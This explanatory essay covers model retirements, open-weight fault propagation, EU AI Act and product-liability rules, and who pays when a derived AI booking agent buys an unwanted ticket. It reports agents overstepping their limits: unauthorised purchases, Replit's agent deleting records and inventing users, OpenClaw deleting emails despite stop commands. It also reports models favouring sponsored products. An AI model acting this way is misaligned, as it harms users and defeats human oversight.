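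The cutoff never took place, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement on 2 December, by which time Cursor had become Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

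Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that they handled about 5% of user traffic. Cursor also had Composer 2, its own model built on open weights. Its users could have kept OpenAI's models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts or going through a cloud provider. A small builder that relied on a single supplier would have had 76 days to replace all the models it used.

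### Open weights have no shutdown date

Suppose the travel company has moved to an open-weight model, and the model's developer discovers that it buys things too readily. The developer can upload a corrected version and delete the old one, but this only stops new downloads from that page. The travel company's server still holds the old weights and can run them without contacting anyone. During the GPT-4o incident, Roetzer, a commentator at the Marketing AI Institute, remarked that nobody could have rolled the update back if the model had been open. The developer could not have, but any deployer that had kept an earlier copy could have returned to it.

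Descendants are harder to repair than copies. The company's fine-tuned model contains the old weights plus the company's changes, so the company has to redo its fine-tuning on the corrected model and repeat its tests. If it used LoRA, it could try adding its existing LoRA weights to the corrected model, but it trained them to fit the old one. Repairing the faulty model does not fix a student model already distilled from it.

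A warning about a model also has to reach the makers of models derived from it, directly or indirectly. Of the 146 recorded descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1, 128 came through just two of its direct descendants. If IBM warned only the makers of direct descendants, and the makers of those two didn't pass the warning on, it would not reach the makers of most of the 146 models. That count also leaves out any models whose uploaders never recorded a parent.

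Notices can still prompt hosting services and popular repackagers, such as the LM Studio community account, to replace the copies they distribute. A developer can also use a notice to recommend a change to the harness, such as requiring approval for every payment, that works before anyone retrains a model. If the developer publishes a test that reveals the fault, even deployers who don't know their model's ancestry can run it, but attackers can also use it to find agents running on unrepaired copies.

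Open weights also have an advantage, because no supplier can change the travel company's copy overnight or switch it off, as happened with Fable 5.

### Whom the developer can't warn

OpenAI emails its retirement notices and lists them on a web page, according to a forum post titled *Deprecation notice*. Anthropic posted the Fable 5 suspension on its status page, which offers update subscriptions. These channels reach account holders and subscribers. If the travel company supplies its booking agent to 200 hotels, the model developer may know the travel company but not the hotels. If the travel company buys access through a reseller, the developer may know only the reseller. If the model is open-weight, the developer may not know any of these businesses.

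Every agent that requests a withdrawn model gets an error message, including agents that no person is watching. But the error arrives only after the model is gone, and a harness may respond by switching to another model without telling anyone. To warn customers before the withdrawal, each company in the chain has to notify its own, which requires it to know which of its agents use the model.

### The same harness with a different model

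Replacing an agent's model can change the agent even if the new model is better. When GitHub announced Fable 5, it claimed that the model completed equivalent coding work with fewer tool calls and less text than earlier Opus models. GitHub published no figures and sells the product, so this is weak evidence. If the claim is right, an agent whose harness stops it after 50 tool calls would get more done with the new model.

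Gringras's experiment, which ran six models in the same harnesses, gives better evidence. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 18.2 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Maverick. In the map-reduce harness, its lead was only 1.8 points (69.7% against 67.9%). A builder who replaced Llama with Opus in that harness to make an agent safer would have gained about a tenth of the improvement expected from the direct scores.

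The supplier's recommended replacement can also behave differently. GitHub suggested replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as more ready to start sub-agents. Whether this happens in Copilot depends on Copilot's harness, but a builder should compare sub-agent counts and costs before and after such a switch.

Changing the model can also change how data is handled. Using Fable 5 in Copilot required Anthropic to keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, while none were retained for the other Claude models there. GitHub left Fable 5 off by default for business customers, and an administrator who turned it on accepted the retention requirement.

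### The deployer's register

After the Fable 5 suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to assess how far they had integrated AI models and how they would keep operating. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* doesn't prescribe a format. A register for the travel company might look like this, with invented entries:

| Agent | Name it requests | Exact version | Supplier | End date | Fallback |
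|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | Dated name | Model A, 3 March 2026 | Developer A | 1 March 2027 | Model B, tested in September |
| Flight sub-agent | None; uses its parent's model | Model A, 3 March 2026 | Developer A | 1 March 2027 | Return the task to the booking agent |
| Refund agent | Alias | Model A, 7 October 2026; before that, 2 September | Cloud reseller | Not announced | Staff handle refunds |
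| Train agent | Local file | Model C plus the company's LoRA weights, with a hash of each file | None | None | Previous files |

Sub-agents need their own rows in the register because a template can give them a different model from their parent's. For an alias, the company should record the date of each version change, since it may be hard to find later. The forum thread with the list of aliases began when a developer asked when "gpt-4o" had started pointing to its snapshot, and the list showed only the current targets. The register should also name the employee who receives the supplier's notices. When a warning arrives, that person can search for the affected version to find every agent that uses it.

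Whenever the model version changes, the company should run its existing tests, including those with the dummy payment tool, on the old and new models side by side. For a hosted model, it can do this only before the old one shuts down. If the new model makes no unauthorised payment in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would pass about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). For agents on an alias, the company can't choose when the version changes, so it has to run a smaller set of tests on a schedule.

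The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. Another Claude model was enough for Copilot users who lost Fable 5, but it would not help a company whose contract with Anthropic had ended or one affected by a fault that all Claude models shared. Those companies would need a second supplier, with the account open, the data terms accepted and the agent already tested on the other model. For payments, the safest fallback may be to stop and ask a person, because an automatic switch could use a model the company has never tested with its payment tool.

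## Who answers for what a derived agent does?

The Lisbon ticket was non-refundable, so the traveller has to seek the money from someone other than the airline. The travel company wrote the booking agent's instructions and gave it a way to pay, but could not inspect the model. The model developer could inspect the model, but never saw the instructions or the payment tool. Both companies controlled something the purchase depended on, but either can argue that it also depended on something outside their control.

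Agents that choose other agents spread responsibility further. Anita Srinivasan, a master's student in law at Berkeley, describes in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal how one company's agent might hand a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. No person picked that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. An opinion article in Observer (2026) describes a similar hypothetical chain in medicine, where agents from several companies help with a diagnosis, write the prescription and dispense it, and the patient gets the wrong drug. In that scenario, each company has at best a log of its own part and nobody has recorded what passed between the agents, so the blame falls on whichever company the patient can see.

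Two kinds of law deal with such cases. Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets duties before anything goes wrong and backs them with fines. Liability law determines who must compensate a person who has been injured.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The definition in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* excludes personal, non-professional use, so the traveller is not a deployer. The travel company is both the provider and the deployer of its booking agent.

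| Role in the Act | In the travel example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| The same, for a model with "systemic risk" | Developer of one of the most advanced models | Also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
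| Provider of a system | Travel company | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI; for high-risk systems, also manage risks, document the system and design it for human oversight |
| Deployer | Travel company | For high-risk systems, follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the duties of model providers. The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, but providers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers who release a model under a truly free licence do not have to provide the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that builds on a small open-weight model may therefore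 receive less information than one that rents a hosted model.

Most of the AI Act's duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones. These include systems used as safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). Booking holidays is not a listed purpose. Lawmakers have also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028. In December 2026, the travel company therefore has few duties under the Act for its booking agent beyond telling customers that the agent is an AI.

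If the company fine-tunes an open-weight model, it might also become the provider of a new model. The Act itself does not settle the question, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to fill the gap. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that this has happened if the computing power $C$ used for the modification exceeds a third of the original amount:

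$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original amount instead uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> for any other model.

The travel company would be far below the threshold. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text it processes. If each of the company's 5,000 transcripts has 2,000 tokens and training goes through them three times, the model processes 30 million tokens. A base model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 500,000 times as much compute.

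By Cursor's account, training Composer 2 from the Kimi base took about three times as much compute as the base itself, or nine times the threshold. Here, by contrast, Cursor would presumably count as the provider of a new model. Its duties would cover only the modification, and would mainly be to document the changes and the new training data. If Moonshot had done the same training itself, the European Commission would have regarded the result as the same model, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pretraining starts as part of that model's lifecycle.

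The threshold is simple and spares small builders a lot of paperwork, but the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behavior has changed. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and a builder who did something similar today would probably not take on a model provider's duties. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

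For whole systems, who counts as the provider depends on what someone does with the system, regardless of compute. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system. A company can put its name on an existing one, modify one substantially, or change an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general chat system to rank job applicants. It becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the purpose, even if it didn't modify the chat system.

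The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but must supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many vendors will presumably do this, since it takes only one sentence in a contract.

These rules fit badly when nobody decides what a system is for. Schnurr describes an agent that is connected to an organisation's information systems and starts contributing to high-risk work that nobody deployed it for. He also describes a hospital that links four systems from different vendors. One vendor recalibrates its system's pre-surgery risk scores, as its approved plan allows. A ward alarm that uses those scores to set its thresholds may then work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm itself. Taken alone, neither system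 has undergone a substantial modification.

In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions. Schnurr's paper had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how far the duties reach.

### Compensation under EU product liability law

The AI Act gives the traveller no claim for compensation. The EU's new product liability rules might, but only for certain kinds of harm. These rules, set out in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives 9 December, as the directive did until it was corrected in May 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to apply to older products.

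Software now counts as a product, and whoever develops it or presents it as their own is its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable if the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and this causes damage, even if it was not careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. Property and data used for professional purposes are largely excluded. The price of an unwanted ticket is not covered, so the traveller would need contract law or another national rule to recover it.

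The directive would apply if the booking agent had instead deleted the traveller's family photographs while looking for a passport scan. The travel company would be liable as the agent's manufacturer, even if the defect came from the hosted model built into the agent. The model developer would also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model had made the agent defective. The developer could avoid liability by proving that the agent's design, or the instructions the travel company gave the developer, caused the defect.

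A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part its modification did not affect. This defence works better for machinery than for neural networks, because fine-tuning on bookings can change a model's behaviour on any subject. The company could at least test whether the original model also deletes photographs.

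Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect arose after they released the product. They lose it if the cause was software or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was still within their control. The developer of a hosted model clearly has such control. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a correction but cannot install it on other people's servers, so its position is less clear. The directive exempts free and open-source software if its supplier acts outside any commercial activity, so the exemption may not cover a large company that gives away a model to attract customers.

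If recovering the photographs cost €2,000 and both companies were liable, the traveller could claim the full amount from either one, which could then try to recover part of it from the other. Neither could reduce the traveller's claim by contract or by blaming a third party. However, a small firm that supplies a software component can agree in advance with the manufacturer that it will not have to contribute.

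The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so a breach of the AI Act might help a claimant. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

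### AB 316 and the Garcia case

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

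An injured person still has to rely on existing law, because AB 316 does not create a new claim. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites one such law, the general responsibility for harm caused by a lack of ordinary care. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence even without AB 316.

The law's effect will depend on how courts separate two similar arguments. The law bars the travel company from arguing that the flight sub-agent bought the ticket on its own initiative, but allows it to argue that nobody could have foreseen the purchase. Defendants will presumably try the second argument often, since companies use agents partly to avoid planning every step. It would be weak for the travel company, which had let a program spend money without checking who approved the purchase.

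*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how far liability might reach up the chain. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Google and Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot app. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after talking for months with an AI companion. Observer reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of an age check, but not for claims about what the chatbot wrote. She also accepted that the defendants could owe users a duty of care, because they had created the risk, could foresee the harm and could reduce it.

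Her decision about Google matters most for derived agents. Google did not operate the chatbot, but the complaint alleged that the company had contributed technology and helped integrate it, and the judge let those claims proceed. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, not whether the defendant is liable. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so it set no precedent, and US courts remain divided on whether software is a product.

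### Where should the cost fall?

One answer is to make the deployer pay. The deployer chose to use the agent, decided what it could do and earned money from it, and is usually the company that the injured customer can find. Observer warns that a supplier's promise to reimburse the deployer does not prevent a lawsuit and almost certainly has a cap. Even so, deployers often assume that their contract with the supplier protects them.

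A deployer cannot repair a hosted model, though. Suppose a fault in one costs each of 2,000 deployers €1,000 a year, and the developer could fix it for €500,000. The fix would save deployers €2 million a year in total, but it is worth only about €1,000 a year to each of them, and the developer loses nothing by waiting unless customers leave. Liability would give the developer a reason to act. The reverse is true of excess permissions, because the travel company can withdraw payment access in minutes and the developer cannot withdraw it.

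Making model developers liable for everything would ignore that difference. Cheong, Hua and colleagues warn in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that extending liability to everyone in the supply chain could penalise companies with little practical control. Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed, because they can neither see how others use their models nor withdraw them.

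Dividing liability by degree of control avoids both extremes and resembles the way the AI Act divides duties. Cheong and colleagues point to older examples, such as the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which coordinates the responsibilities of several kinds of financial firm. The weakness of this approach is that fault is hard to prove. The same harmful output could result from careless testing, a risk that a company knowingly took, or a choice it made to avoid something worse, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Cheong and colleagues therefore suggest imposing strict liability for certain harms and shifting the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence. The EU directive contains versions of both.

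Another approach borrows from the law of agency, which covers people such as brokers and lawyers who act for someone else. A principal authorises an agent, the agent agrees, and the principal bears the consequences of what the agent does within that authority. A related doctrine, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. By analogy, whoever sent the booking agent would answer for its purchases.

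Cheong and colleagues argue that US agency law does not fit AI agents, for three reasons.

- Agency law assumes one principal and one agent in each relationship. The company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the agent builder and the user all shape what an AI agent does.
- Human agents owe their principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. AI agents fail at each. Cheong and colleagues cite a study in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and another in which the text processed for the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs, so an agent could not reliably state the cost in advance.
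- Liability cannot deter an AI agent, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. It is also hard to apply the tests for whether an employee was acting within the job, since courts look at things like personal motives.

These are good reasons not to treat the software as a legal agent with its own duties, but weaker reasons not to make a principal pay. An employer is liable even if the employee has no money, and the software's lack of assets makes it more important to find someone who can pay. Choosing the principal is harder, because the travel company and the traveller both instructed the booking agent. Cheong and colleagues themselves accept that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, take the milder view that agency, product liability and contract law each give partial guidance.

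Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. Legislators would decide how companies share liability when their agents combine without a person's direct authorisation. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

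AB 316 covers any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, so when several companies are involved, all of them seem to lose the defence that the AI acted autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the text does not specify which company loses it. She is right, however, that there is a gap when fault has to be divided among them, because that requires evidence of what each agent received and did.

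Companies may not create this evidence voluntarily because, as Observer points out, a record of a handoff also assigns blame. Observer expects large customers to press for these records before regulators do, much as insurers and buyers brought about maintenance records in aviation. A legal requirement would not depend on customers' bargaining power. Even a complete record would show only what passed between the agents, not why a model acted as it did.

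### The Lisbon ticket, settled four times

Suppose the travel company's terms promised customers that it would buy nothing without their approval. The traveller's simplest claim is then against the travel company for breaking that promise, whatever caused the purchase. The cause affects whether the company can recover the money from anyone else. The outcomes below are likely rather than certain, because national laws and contracts differ.

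The fault may lie in the base model, if it tends to complete a purchase whenever a task hints at one. The company then repays the traveller and claims against the model developer, but its contract with the developer may cap or exclude such claims. The company would also have to show that its own prompt and tools were not to blame. To test this, it could run the model with a neutral prompt and a dummy payment tool, provided it knows which snapshot bought the ticket and can still use it. If the developer has shut that snapshot down, the company is left with its old logs, which record the model's behaviour only in the company's harness.

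**The builder's prompt.** The company's system prompt told the agent to secure good fares before they sold out. The company repays the traveller and can't recover the money from anyone else. This cause is the easiest to prove because a person wrote the prompt, but proving it requires the company to have kept the version in use that day. In the original case, the booking agent itself wrote "secure the best fare". An investigator who found those words in the logs might still be unable to tell whether the model, the system prompt or the traveller's request had led to them.

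**Excess permissions.** The booking agent passed payment access to the flight sub-agent, which did not need it. The company is again responsible because it could have blocked the purchase, even if the model also misread the task. If the company had bought the agent from another builder whose template let every sub-agent make payments, a court might divide the loss between the builder for choosing that default and the company for leaving it in place. If the agents had shared credentials, the company could not prove which of them passed on the right to buy.

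**A third party's agent.** While working, the booking agent finds another firm's fare-hunting agent, which buys the ticket. The traveller has no contract with that firm and may never learn its name. The travel company repays the fare because it let its agent delegate the work, and then has to seek compensation from a firm that none of its employees chose. In a California court, the company could present evidence of the other firm's fault, but could not argue in its defence that either agent acted autonomously. The case might depend on what the booking agent asked for. If it asked for fares and the other agent bought one, the other firm is probably at fault, but if it asked the other agent to secure a fare, the travel company has a much weaker claim. Without a shared record, each firm could produce a different version of the request or fail to produce one at all.

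### A named owner without control

Repaying the traveller does not stop the agent from buying another ticket. Observer recommends that each deployed system have one named person with the authority to change it or shut it down. This gives colleagues and customers someone to contact. It could also give the company someone to blame for a purchase that this person could not realistically have prevented.

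*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes people who could not prevent harm even though they were supervising their agents. An investor using Replit's coding agent wrote his main restrictions in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and invented 4,000 users. A researcher at Meta told OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her decision, but the agent's memory system lost that instruction. The agent kept deleting messages while she sent several stop commands from her phone, and it stopped only when she ended the process by hand.

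Huang's explanation is that people authorise a task, but the software prompts them to approve individual operations. Each operation may look reasonable even if together they lead to a result nobody wanted. The log might record 47 approvals without showing that the person ever saw the likely outcome. This explanation fits the Replit case better than the OpenClaw case, where the researcher had stated the limit clearly and the system failed to follow it.

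Having many agents makes the problem worse. If one employee is responsible for 300 agents and each asks for 40 approvals a day, the employee has 12,000 requests to decide, or one every 2.4 seconds of an eight-hour day without breaks. After an accident, the company could find an approval with the employee's name on it, but it would be poor evidence that the employee had made a real choice.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight, though Huang notes that it does not specify whether people should oversee single operations or outcomes. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The travel company could apply the same standard to its booking agent, although the law doesn't require it. The owner would need a stop control that works through the harness rather than a message to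 the model, a daily spending limit across all sub-agents combined, and few enough agents to follow what they are doing.

The company should remain liable to the customer and other outsiders even after it names an employee as owner. It should hold that employee responsible only for decisions they had the information and power to make. If the owner had asked the company to remove the sub-agents' payment access and a manager had refused, the manager should answer for the ticket.
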